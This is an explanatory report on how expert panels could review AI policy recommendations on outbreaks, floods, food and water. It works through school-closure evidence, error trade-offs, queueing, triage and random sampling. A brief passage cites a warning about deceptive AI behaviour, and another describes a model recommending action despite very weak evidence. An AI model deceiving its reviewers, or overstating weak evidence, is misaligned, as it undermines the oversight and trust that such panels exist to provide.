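# Expert panels reviewing AI recommendations on pandemics, climate, food and water

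## What it means for experts to review an AI's recommendation

In an expert review of AI recommendations, a group of human specialists judges advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system before a government acts on it. The advice may concern an outbreak, a flood plan, a failing harvest or a shrinking reservoir. Health agencies already use AI to forecast outbreaks, estimate local risks and support operational decisions, according to *Leveraging AI for infectious disease modelling and public health decision making*, an account of a World Health Organization (WHO) forum. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, assist the officials who set pandemic policy. It argues that governments have often reacted to case surges or political pressure instead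 of planning ahead.

In this report, a recommendation is an AI output that proposes an action, together with the facts, forecasts and value judgments behind it. The panel is the group of human experts who judge the recommendation before anyone acts on it. The deciding body is the minister, agency or authority with the legal power to act on the panel's verdict, and it usually makes the final decision.

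### One recommendation, taken apart

In this invented example, a new respiratory virus is spreading through a region of two million people and the hospitals are filling up. The health authority's AI system recommends closing every school for four weeks from Monday, and predicts that this will cut deaths by 30%. The recommendation has four parts, and different people are competent to judge them.

| Part | In the example | Who can judge it |
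|---|---|---|
| Facts | Case counts, free hospital beds, infections traced to classrooms | Laboratory staff, hospital managers, and the officials who collect the region's data |
| Forecast | Deaths fall by 30% if schools close | Epidemiologists and disease modellers |
| Value judgments | Fewer deaths are worth four weeks of lost schooling | Paediatricians, teachers and economists can describe the losses; the deciding body answers for the choice |
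| Action | Every school shuts on Monday | Head teachers, local officials, lawyers |

Facts are the easiest part of a recommendation to check, though even they can mislead. *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*, a review of influenza research, distinguishes closing a school from dismissing its pupils. After a dismissal the building stays open, and staff can still feed children from poor families or look after the children of essential workers. It was not always clear which of the two a study had measured. So when an AI system cites evidence that "closures work", someone on the panel has to ask whether the schools closed or only dismissed their pupils.

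The forecast is harder to check, because nobody can observe the same region with its schools both open and shut. Ragonnet, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, simulated the epidemics of 74 countries, then reran them with schools open throughout. Their central estimates of the effect of closures ranged from a 73% cut in deaths in Thailand to a 7% rise in the United Kingdom. In nine countries closures may have increased deaths, partly by shifting infections towards older people. The uncertainty was wide, and closures clearly reduced deaths in only 20 countries. A panel that reads "30% fewer deaths" would want to know which countries' data the figure is based on.

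A recommendation to close schools for four weeks depends on a forecast of how the disease will spread. *Dynamic modelling of costs and health consequences of school closure*, a Norwegian study of pandemic influenza, found that the best length for closing secondary schools was four weeks if each infected person would infect 2.5 others in a population without immunity, and eight weeks if each would infect only 1.5. An error in estimating how many others each person would infect would make the proposed length wrong even if every case count were right.

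When people repeat a forecast, they also tend to start treating it as fact. The UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 wrote in an executive summary that modelling had "established" that an earlier lockdown would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the country's statistics watchdog, objected in *presentation of modelling in the module 2 report* that this wording overstated the certainty. It also found that the figure described a different scenario, in which both the lockdown and the voluntary measures before it came a week earlier. The inquiry had years to check its claim, while a panel may have only two days to review an AI's recommendation.

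Value judgments are easy to miss because they are often part of the technical goal. *The Effects of School Closures on Influenza Outbreaks and Pandemics*, a review of simulation studies, cites a model in which the best time to close schools was earlier for lowering the outbreak's peak than for lowering the total number of cases. Two AI systems with the same data but different goals could therefore recommend different dates. The Norwegian study found most closures of primary schools and kindergartens too expensive because parents lose work, but that result depends on what Norway will pay for a year of healthy life. The effects on children also matter. *The unintended health effects of US COVID-19 lockdowns*, a systematic review, found that lockdowns and school closures often went together with worse mental health, more obesity and setbacks in learning, with disproportionate harm among vulnerable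 groups.

Experts can measure losses such as missed school days, but they have no special authority to say how many of those days a prevented death is worth. Hallett's *Module 2 Report* for the UK Covid-19 inquiry found that none of the four UK governments had looked hard enough at what school closures would do to children. It also criticised ministers for repeating that they were "following the science", because the phrase gave the false impression that scientists' advice alone settled the decisions. Ministers would find it just as convenient to say they were "following the AI".

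When experts review the action an AI recommends, the main danger is that the recommendation leaves out an option. Fumanelli, Guzzetta and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of school-based mitigation measures on the transmission of respiratory pathogens*, modelled an Italian province in spring 2021. They tracked the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects; an outbreak grows when it is above 1. It was 0.94 under the measures in force, which included long spells of distance learning, and 1.38 with schools open and no precautions. With schools open, weekly tests for all pupils and teachers, and quarantines for affected classes, it was 0.95. Pupils in that scenario missed about 10 of 48 school days, against about 27 under the actual measures.

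Whether weekly testing would work in the invented region depends on its laboratories. In the Italian model, every positive result from the weekly screening needed a laboratory test to confirm it. If the screening test wrongly flagged 1% of uninfected people, these confirmations added 10% or less to the number of laboratory tests the province was already running. If it wrongly flagged 10%, they added almost 60%. A laboratory manager could say at once whether the laboratories could handle the extra tests, but a modeller probably could not. *Exploring integrated advice and avian influenza knowledge gaps* describes a 2024 Dutch bird-flu exercise in which the organisers grouped experts by discipline in the morning and mixed them in the afternoon.

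A panel may also conclude that the evidence supports no recommendation. AI systems seem less likely to reach that conclusion. *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair* describes a language model that drafted a surgical guideline from a fixed body of evidence. Where that evidence was very weak, the model tended to recommend something anyway, while the human panel on the same subject had stayed neutral.

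### Four ways a review can end

A recommendation is sound if its facts are right, its forecast fits the evidence available at the time, the deciding body is willing to defend the recommendation's value judgments, and people can carry out the action. Soundness doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and an unsound recommendation can still turn out well by luck.

| | The panel accepts | The panel refuses |
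|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | Schools close and the outbreak slows | False rejection: schools stay open and hospitals overflow |
| **Unsound** | False acceptance: children lose a month of school for little or no gain | Schools stay open, and rightly |

Wrongly opening schools and wrongly closing them can both cause deaths. In the Italian model, opening schools without precautions led to about four times as many hospital admissions and deaths as the measures in force. In the nine countries that Ragonnet and colleagues flagged, closing schools may have caused deaths in addition to the lost schooling.

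A panel can accept less bad advice by rejecting more recommendations, but it will then reject more good advice too. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error by pooling ten datasets in which 1,229 people answered questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. When the AI contradicted a person's own answer, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

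Signal detection theory, which Berger and colleagues apply to these figures, separates a reviewer's skill at telling good advice from bad from the reviewer's general readiness to accept advice. The measure of skill is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of correct advice that people accept, F is the share of wrong advice that they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. With H at 34% and F at 20%, d′ comes to about 0.43, which is low. Now keep the skill the same and make the reviewers stricter. If they cut their acceptance of wrong advice from 20% to 5%, their acceptance of correct advice drops to about 11%. If they want to accept 80% of correct advice, they will also accept about 66% of the wrong advice. This is a rough calculation from pooled averages, and it concerns individuals with yes-or-no questions, so it cannot predict a panel's error rates.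 But any reviewer with limited skill faces some version of the same exchange.

Changing the review procedure can change how often each kind of error occurs without eliminating errors. Berger and colleagues recombined their data to see what would happen if a person and the AI answered separately and a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled disagreements. Disagreements were settled in the AI's favor 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary AI advice, mainly because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. Whether this procedure is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and for school closures the harms may be very unequal.

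The better remedy is more skill, which usually takes time to gain. Reviewers may need another week of data, a second model, or a call to someone who ran the last closure. In an outbreak, waiting has the same effect as refusing the recommendation for that time. Hallett summed up the UK response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a lost month. She wrote that if milder restrictions had come sooner, the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary. A slow review can therefore last past the point when milder restrictions would have worked.

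### Judging work that the panel could not have done

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics and do a growing share of the leading AI companies' research. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but no such checker exists for a plan to close schools.

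AI systems have a weaker record on messier decisions, at least on the latest measurements. For *EuroExec* (2026), experts spent more than 4,000 hours assessing AI answers to 413 decisions of the kind that European executives face, or nearly ten hours per decision. The best models solved about half, and human experts solved more than 90%. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test, so the gap may have narrowed.

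The work behind a recommendation can simply be too much for a panel to check. Ragonnet and colleagues ran 280,000 computing steps for each of 74 countries to fit their model, about 20 million in all. No committee can redo that in a meeting, and this was a single study by human researchers. An AI system that writes and runs its own models could give a panel several such analyses at once, in code that none of the members wrote.

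Reviewers who feel unqualified to challenge a complex system may defer to its apparent expertise. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, describes this pattern in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine despite conflicting evidence. It easily leads to rubber-stamping, or approval without any checking that could have led to refusal. Some reviewers also lack the power to object. In 2020 England's exams regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

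A panel also cannot settle the matter by asking the system to explain itself. In July 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke of "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

### Panels that already exist

Bengio was speaking as co-chair of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is different from the kind of panel that would review a school closure. The UN body has 40 members and studies the capabilities, risks and benefits of AI itself. It doesn't set rules or prescribe policy, according to Lennon and Mohamed in *Putting humans at the centre*. It synthesises existing research into annual reports, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its findings might help a health authority decide how far to trust AI systems in general, but not whether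 to shut its schools on Monday.

The closer comparisons are with bodies that judge specific advice or evidence, most of which comes from people and conventional computer models. *Enhancing the use of economic evidence in vaccination policy and decision making* describes how, at the WHO's vaccine advisory group, SAGE, a few members and outside experts review the evidence and draft options before the group recommends a policy. A second WHO committee examines modelling analyses for SAGE but cannot make decisions, according to the *Report from the World Health Organization's immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory committee*. In 2023, 88% of countries had national vaccine panels, and *Strengthening National Immunization Technical Advisory Groups* reports that 84% of these panels issued a recommendation that decision-makers adopted that year. Hurricane forecasters compare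 the output of several computer models before they issue an official forecast. Famine reviewers check whether the evidence supports a finding of famine before officials announce one.

A limited search up to early December 2026 found no published trial in which a whole panel reviewed a leading AI model's policy advice. Anyone designing such a panel has to rely on evidence from related settings, much of it about reviewers working alone.

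*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports the most comparable trial, in which a board of cancer specialists at a German hospital considered 17 patients. The board made each decision as usual and only then saw the advice of two small AI models that ran on an ordinary laptop. It substantially changed one decision, after a model's output included a scan finding that nobody had followed up. Board members marked the advice as potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings for one model and 17% for the other. Because the ethics committee required the board to decide first, the trial cannot show what happens when experts see the AI's answer before forming their own.

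Other studies collected experts' individual scores but no joint verdict. Wong, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation and Performance of Large Language Models*, asked 16 doctors and nurses in Hong Kong to rate AI advice on hospital infections. The advice scored fairly well overall, but a closer reading found serious mistakes, such as a plan to treat tuberculosis based on a test that other bacteria can also turn positive. Doctors gave an average of 38.8 points out of 50 and nurses 32.1, which suggests that a panel's verdict could depend on who its members are. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), subject experts judged most policy recommendations from older models to be actionable, which is an easier standard to meet than being correct.

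The example closest to food supply is *Integrating Domain Adaptation and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Saline-Alkali Land Reclamation Planning* (2026). Thirty-one experts scored AI plans for restoring salty farmland in 12 Chinese regions without knowing which system wrote each plan. Average scores ranged from about 6.5 to 7.6 out of 10. Field tests have begun, but the researchers have not yet reported any soil or crop results.

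## How fast a panel can work and which recommendations it should see

A full review of an AI recommendation can take three kinds of time. Experts need time to read the recommendation and check its claims, and time to deliberate, which means comparing findings, arguing and agreeing on a verdict. For some questions, they also have to wait for evidence, such as a laboratory result, another week of case counts or a harvest. For example, experts have already scored the AI plans for salty farmland, but finding out whether any of them works will take at least one growing season.

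### Three clocks

More reviewers can finish the reading and checking sooner. If a recommendation needs 24 hours of expert work that can be split into equal, independent parts, twelve people can finish it in two hours. Often the work can't be split this way, because whoever checks the forecast needs the case counts that a colleague is still checking.

How long it takes to check an AI output also depends on its content and on who checks it. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, a commentary on the use of AI in research, argue that nobody can infer this time from the output's length. A short answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. An expert can sometimes assess in minutes a claim that would take a novice days. A health authority with a pile of unread wastewater analyses might therefore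 gain more from one wastewater specialist than from several general epidemiologists.

Adding people tends to lengthen the deliberation. If every member speaks for five minutes about a recommendation, a panel of 12 needs an hour and a panel of 24 needs two. Since everyone attends the whole meeting, the total time rises from 12 expert-hours to 48. The number of pairs who might disagree grows from 66 to 276. Splitting the panel into smaller groups avoids this, but then experts from fewer disciplines review each recommendation.

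Adding reviewers to a panel cannot shorten a crop trial, because the crop still has to ripen. In science, at least, AI has so far sped up producing ideas more than testing them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and, overall, having a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. These are the scientists' own estimates, and a longer list of ideas may do no harm if the best ones still get tested. But the scientists also reported substantial demand for ways to verify AI output. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that AI helped them less in the laboratory. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery still depends on kinds of work that AI may not yet do well.

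A panel should ask early whether a recommendation depends on evidence that doesn't exist yet. If it does, someone should order the laboratory test or field trial on the first day, so the experts can review the recommendation while they wait for the results.

### When advice arrives faster than experts can check it

Verification pressure is the checking work that arrives divided by the checking work that the panel can do in the same time. The measure comes from You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, who developed it for scientific journals and conferences. For a panel it becomes:

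verification pressure = (recommendations arriving per week × expert-hours to check each one) ÷ expert-hours available per week

share checked = the smaller of 1 and (1 ÷ verification pressure)

A panel of 12 experts who each give 20 hours a week has 240 expert-hours weekly. If each recommendation needs 24 expert-hours, the panel can check 10 a week. If 40 arrive in a week, the verification pressure is 40 × 24 ÷ 240 = 4, and the panel can check only a quarter of them.

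A panel may spend 24 hours checking a recommendation and still not settle the question. You et al. account for this by dividing the time a check takes by a number between 0 and 1 that represents how decisive the resulting evidence is. Checking a careful mathematical proof may take months but largely settles the matter, whereas a simulation may be quick to rerun yet omit the mechanism that matters. If 24 hours of work on an outbreak forecast earns a score of one half, the effective time is 48 hours, the panel's real capacity is 5 a week, and 40 arrivals produce a pressure of 8. Nobody has measured such scores for policy advice. The adjustment is mainly useful as a reminder not to count every rerun of a model as a completed check.

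What happens to the other three quarters? In the model of You and colleagues, reviewers judge unchecked work by cheap signs of quality, such as polish or apparent technical depth. The reviewers' score for unchecked work then equals its true value plus a random error. Let q be the share that reviewers check and r the size of these errors relative to the real differences in quality (as a ratio of variances). The correlation between scores and true quality is then

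ρ = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

With a quarter checked and errors as large as the real differences (r = 1), ρ is 0.8, where 1 would mean that scores follow quality perfectly. This formula applies when every score blends checked and unchecked judgment. A panel that checks some recommendations thoroughly and the others not at all does worse. On the same assumptions, its correlation is 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q) × r), or about 0.76, and it drops to 0.5 if r is 4. Real panels could do worse still, because the model treats errors as random. If wrong advice is unusually persuasive, quick judgment will favour it.

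A pressure below 1 doesn't guarantee a quick answer either. Recommendations arrive irregularly, some take much longer to check than others, and a busy panel has little spare time in which to catch up. The simplest model of a queue gives the average time from arrival to the end of checking, in weeks, as

average time = 1 ÷ (capacity per week − arrivals per week)

For the panel that can check 10 a week, the results are as follows.

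| Arrivals per week | Verification pressure | Average time from arrival to completed check | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 0.95 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 40 | 4 | No stable average | Grows by about 30 a week |

Going from 9 arrivals to 9.5 adds about 6% to the work and doubles the average time. The formula assumes that recommendations arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that checking times vary randomly, with many short checks and a few very long ones, and that the whole panel works on one recommendation at a time in order of arrival. If every check took exactly the same time, the averages for 5, 9 and 9.5 arrivals would fall to 0.15, 0.55 and 1.05 weeks. In an emergency, the formula probably underestimates the queue, because when an outbreak reaches several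 districts in the same week, their requests for advice arrive together. None of these figures includes time for deliberation or for new evidence.

By the same arithmetic, a little spare capacity greatly reduces delays. With 9.5 arrivals a week, one more expert at 20 hours raises capacity from 10 to about 10.8 and cuts the average time from two weeks to about five days. A panel that is busy 95% of the time will give its advice on a fast outbreak too late, though an official may think it efficient.

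### What happened in science

Scientific publishing already receives AI-assisted work faster than volunteers can check it. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, according to arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which names AI tools as one cause of the growth. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it described as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

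Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, and the total might have been higher without it. But the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors in large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted the day after the announcement. A government that let each department send the panel two AI recommendations a week would have a similar problem, because the total would still grow with the number of departments.

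A cap on the total number of recommendations would protect the reviewers, but it could also exclude sound ones. Avasthi (2026) objects that under arXiv's rule, how much enters the record now depends on volunteer moderators' time rather than on how much science people do. Even papers that arXiv rejects count towards a submitter's limit. The objection carries more weight for policy advice. A researcher can post a third paper next month, but turning away a sound flood warning because it exceeds a quota is a false rejection, and the flood may come before the warning can be resubmitted.

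On 6 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI released a much larger batch of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). An average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by its paid ChatGPT Pro service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. At 24 expert-hours per manuscript, a low estimate for a hard proof, the panel of 12 would need 72 weeks to check them all.

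A computer can do most of this work for many of the results. OpenAI published versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem and work out what the result means, as Celik and Al-Hashimi point out. Other manuscripts had no Lean version. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's caution that some of these "could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and that the other two depended on the same construction. Three withdrawals out of 722 don't give an error rate, since nobody could have read the rest in a day.

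OpenAI did consult experts before the release. On 21 September it announced that an independent group of mathematicians would guide the review and communication of its results. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* records that the model had by then resolved more than 100 open problems, though its training had begun only on 28 August. The release came fifteen days after the announcement and covered 372 problems. The two counts may use different definitions, but reviewers who had planned their time around the September figure would have had far too little in October. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the advising mathematicians as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion". Policy advice, like the manuscripts without a Lean version, has no formal proof that a computer can check.

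*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) gives an economic argument that recruiting more reviewers may not be enough. In the model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the journal editor sees only its scope, meaning how ambitious the project looks. When ambitious work is hard to produce, weaker researchers tend not to imitate it, so scope helps the editor decide where to direct scrutiny. AI makes ambitious-looking work easy to produce. To keep telling strong researchers from weak ones, the editor has to demand ever broader projects, which take longer to review. The editor also has to move some scrutiny from strong work to weak work, so that imitation is less rewarding. Reviewers, who volunteer because they expect to contribute to science, see the average quality of their assignments fall and give less time.

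Past a certain point in this model, easier production stops increasing verified knowledge and can reduce it, even though the editor makes the best possible choices. If the editor could observe quality directly, easier production would never reduce verified knowledge and could increase it. Better early screening and faster checking both help.

Achim's result is theoretical, and a policy panel differs from a journal. A government can pay its experts, so they are less likely to leave when the work gets dull. Still, some of the pattern appears in publishing data. Achim cites a large submission system in which invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, so the total number of acceptances may hardly have changed. Achim also cites research finding that more sophisticated writing went with less success in getting published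 among manuscripts written with AI help, but with more success among those written by people alone. A panel that chooses its reading by how thorough a recommendation looks would be relying on a sign that AI can now produce with almost no effort.

### The price of waiting

When cases double every 5 days, they multiply by 2^(t/5) in t days, or by about 2.6 in one week and 7 in two. If a panel receives 9.5 recommendations a week and takes two weeks on average to return each one, an outbreak would be about seven times as large after that average wait as when the recommendation arrived.

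Average waiting times understate the damage from delay. Suppose the panel answers one request at once and another after two weeks. The first outbreak hasn't grown and the second has grown sevenfold, so the average growth is fourfold. If both requests had waited the average time of one week, each outbreak would have grown only 2.6-fold.

Whether a review is worth its delay depends on what it prevents and what it costs. Review pays when

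p × c × L > D + (1 − p) × f × B

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, c is the share of wrong recommendations that the panel catches, and L is the loss avoided by catching one. On the other side, D is the loss caused by the delay, f is the share of sound recommendations that the panel wrongly rejects, and B is the benefit lost each time.

Suppose an AI system advises a region to send all its spare intensive-care staff to one city. The advice has a 20% chance of being wrong, and following wrong advice would cause 100 deaths. The panel catches 60% of such errors, so its review prevents 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 = 12 deaths on average. It also rejects 10% of sound advice, which causes 50 deaths each time, or 0.8 × 0.1 × 50 = 4 deaths on average. Before counting the effects of delay, the review therefore saves 8 lives on average. Now suppose that 5 deaths are already unavoidable today,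 and that this number grows in proportion to the number of cases until the region acts.

| Length of review | Cases multiply by | Lives lost through delay | Net lives saved by review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 days | 1.5 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 7 days | 2.6 | 8.2 | −0.2 |
| 14 days | 7.0 | 29.8 | −21.8 |

In this example a three-day review is clearly worthwhile and a seven-day review is not, even though the table assumes that both catch the same share of errors. If the extra four days raised that share from 60% to 95%, the seven-day review would save about 7 more lives and come out slightly ahead of the three-day one.

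Rejecting sound advice can make a review worthless even without a delay. If this panel rejected 30% of sound advice instead of 10%, the resulting deaths would rise from 4 to 12, canceling out all the lives it saves by catching errors. In Berger and colleagues' data, individual reviewers turned down correct advice quite often when it contradicted their own answer, so a designer shouldn't assume that the rate of false rejection is low.

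The panel will know these numbers only roughly. It can estimate c and f from past cases, or by inserting known mistakes into its own queue. The specialists can give a low and a high figure for each loss. If review is worthwhile at both ends of the range, the panel should review the recommendation. If the answer changes within the range, a shorter review of the weakest claim is usually better than a long argument about the arithmetic.

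The harm from delay also varies by field. An outbreak grows exponentially, so each day of waiting does more harm than the last. A reservoir in a drought may fall by a similar amount every week. Advice on which crop to plant loses little value until the planting season closes, then loses nearly all of it. A warning to leave a flood plain becomes useless once water covers the road. For each recommendation, the panel should therefore ask for the last date on which it can be acted on and how much harm each day of delay would do until then.

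### Sorting the recommendations

If a panel receives 40 recommendations a week and has time for 10 full checks, somebody has to choose which 10 to check. People who work with AI already make such choices informally. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output, and they did so more often when a request needed greater expertise. This suggests that expert users give more attention to harder questions, although the scientists may also have checked other answers outside the chat. A panel that advises a government needs to make this choice openly and by a fixed procedure.

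Four questions are enough for a first sorting:

1. Stakes: how much harm follows if the recommendation is wrong and people act on it, or if it is sound and nobody does?
2. Reversibility: can the deciding body undo the action within days and at a tolerable cost?
3. Deadline: on what date does waiting remove the option, or cost more than review can save?
4. Checkability: do the evidence and the right experts exist, and can they settle the main claims before that date?

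The answers lead to six routes. For low-stakes reversible actions, the route is the same whether or not the recommendation can be checked. For low-stakes actions that are hard to undo, one specialist decides whether a check can be done in time.

| Stakes | Easy to undo? | Checkable before the deadline? | Route | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Either | Officials act at once; the panel checks a random sample later | Moving a mobile testing van to another town |
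| Low | No | Yes | One specialist checks before anyone acts | Destroying one store of possibly mouldy grain |
| Low | No | No | Officials hold back and choose a smaller step that they can undo | Sealing a village well on an unconfirmed test |
| High | Yes | Yes | The full panel reviews; a small start may go ahead meanwhile | Restricting water use across a city for a month |
| High | Yes | No | The deciding body starts in one area, with conditions for stopping, and the panel reviews the results | Weekly testing in all schools |
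| High | No | Yes | The full panel reviews first, and nobody acts before its verdict | Culling all the poultry in a region |

A seventh case, the hardest, is a recommendation that has high stakes, cannot be reversed, and cannot be checked in time. An example is an order to replace a region's entire seed stock with an untested variety before next week's planting. The panel should say that it cannot approve the recommendation and name the missing evidence. The deciding body then takes a default action it chose in advance, while someone starts gathering that evidence.

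Suppose experts also need half an hour to sort each of the week's 40 recommendations, or 20 hours in total. Twenty-six are low in stakes and easy to undo, so the panel reviews a sample of 2, at 4 hours each. Six are low in stakes but hard to undo, and each needs 4 hours from one specialist. Five need a full review of 24 hours each. The remaining three have high stakes but can't be checked in time, so the panel takes 8 hours on each to set conditions for a trial or name the missing evidence. This work takes 196 of the panel's 240 hours, leaving almost a fifth of its time free for surges. Without sorting, the panel would fall behind by 30 recommendations a week. These proportions are invented, and in a severe emergency far more of the 40 would have high stakes.

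When each day of delay does a steady amount of harm, the panel can minimize the total by dividing each recommendation's daily harm by the hours of checking it needs, then starting with the highest result. Suppose that delaying one recommendation does 6 units of harm a day and checking it takes 24 hours, while delaying another does 4 units a day and checking it takes 8 hours. The panel should check the second one first, even though delaying it does less harm per day. Hard deadlines override this order.

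The most direct way sorting can fail is to put a dangerous recommendation on the low-stakes route, where officials may act on it before any expert sees it. The AI system that wrote a recommendation therefore shouldn't be the only judge of its stakes. Two people from different disciplines could sort each recommendation separately and send it to the more cautious route when they disagree. They should look at the proposed action and its effects, since AI can easily produce confident language, long reference lists and professional formatting for any proposal. AI filters that reject weak recommendations can reduce the number the panel receives, but no expert sees the ones they wrongly reject.

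Small decisions can also add up. An order to take slightly more water from one stretch of a river may be harmless and easy to reverse, but 50 such orders in the same week could leave towns downstream without water. Someone has to total the low-stakes actions by river, district or supply chain, and send them to the panel together when the total exceeds a limit.

Several recommendations may also share one mistake, as the three withdrawn mathematical manuscripts did. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a map that links each claim to its sources, its assumptions and the decisions that depend on it, and records who has checked what. If 15 recommendations depend on the same rainfall forecast, the experts can check that forecast once, at the start. If it later turns out to be wrong, they can use the map to find all 15 recommendations.

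The same commentary defines verification debt as the checking that people still have to do before they can rely on a claim. The debt arises only when someone carries an unchecked claim into a later claim or decision, and it doesn't mean that the claim is false. For example, an unread forecast creates no debt until a later plan treats its numbers as settled. Before each important decision, Celik and Al-Hashimi want an accountable person either to have the remaining claims checked or to accept the risk explicitly. This seems a realistic standard for a panel with too little time, because it allows unchecked advice into a decision as long as someone accountable accepts the risk.

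### Sampling what nobody reads

Most low-stakes recommendations will take effect without an expert reading them. The panel can still estimate how many are wrong by checking a random sample. If a share e of all recommendations is wrong, the chance that 300 random checks find no error is (1 − e)^300. For e = 1%, this is about 5%. If the panel finds no errors in 300 checks, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A single error among the 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%.

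That result assumes that the reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch 60% of errors and find none in a sample of 300, the true error rate is below about 1.7%. The panel also has to choose the sample at random, after the AI has produced the recommendations. If the panel instead picks recommendations that look suspicious or are quick to check, the sample gives no such limit.

The limit applies only to the batch the sample came from. At 2 checks a week, as in the example above, the panel would need almost three years to reach 300, and by then the AI's supplier would probably have replaced the model several times. A new model, a new disease or a new source of data should restart the count. If the panel used its spare 44 hours a week for 11 more checks, it would finish in about five months, which may still be too slow. Checking only one question, such as whether the cited data exist,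 would allow a larger sample but would measure only that kind of error.

Random checks may also encourage more careful work. In a model by You and colleagues, authors divide their effort between being right and looking right, and the reward for looking right is proportional to the share of work that nobody checks. If this reward is large enough, authors who care only about the outcome put no effort into being right, even at a journal with an excellent record. Departments and software suppliers that send recommendations to a panel could face the same temptation. If the panel checks 2 of 26 recommendations at random, each has about an 8% chance of being reviewed, which is a weak deterrent by itself. The deterrent would be stronger if a serious error sent all recommendations from the same source to full review for the next month.

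Random sampling is a poor way to find a rare but disastrous recommendation. If a system issues 10,000 recommendations and one of them would poison a city's water supply, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. The other 97% of the time, the panel may find nothing wrong and correctly report a low error rate, while the dangerous recommendation goes into effect. To have a 95% chance of including it, the panel would have to check 9,500 recommendations. It would take far less work to have an expert review every recommendation that affects drinking water treatment before anyone acts on it, however good the system's average record is.

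## Choosing the experts and collecting their judgments

Whoever picks the experts can influence the panel's verdict. People with one viewpoint may choose members who share it, a practice known as committee stacking. The second edition of the World Health Organization's *Handbook for Guideline Development* (2014) sets out a procedure for writing health guidelines that includes several defences against this. An update was in progress in 2025, according to WHO's *Guidelines Review Committee*. WHO designed the procedure for evidence from human researchers and for work that takes far longer than a few days. A panel that reviews urgent AI advice would have to appoint its members and examine their interests before the first emergency.

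### Who appoints the panel

WHO divides the work among four groups, each of which has a rough equivalent in the review of AI recommendations.

| WHO group | Usual size | What it does | Equivalent for AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering group of WHO staff | 4–10 | Drafts the questions, picks the experts, manages conflicts of interest | A permanent office that supports the panel |
| Systematic review team | 2–6 or more | Collects and assesses the evidence | Analysts who check data and rerun models |
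| Guideline development group of outside experts | 10–20 | Formulates the recommendations | The panel |
| External review group | 5–20 | Looks for errors and unclear wording in the draft | Second readers, if time allows |

The experts who formulate a WHO guideline generally don't carry out the evidence review themselves. They serve as individuals and don't represent their employers, and WHO pays only their expenses. A panel that needs 20 hours a week from its members would have to pay them, and the fee shouldn't depend on their verdict.

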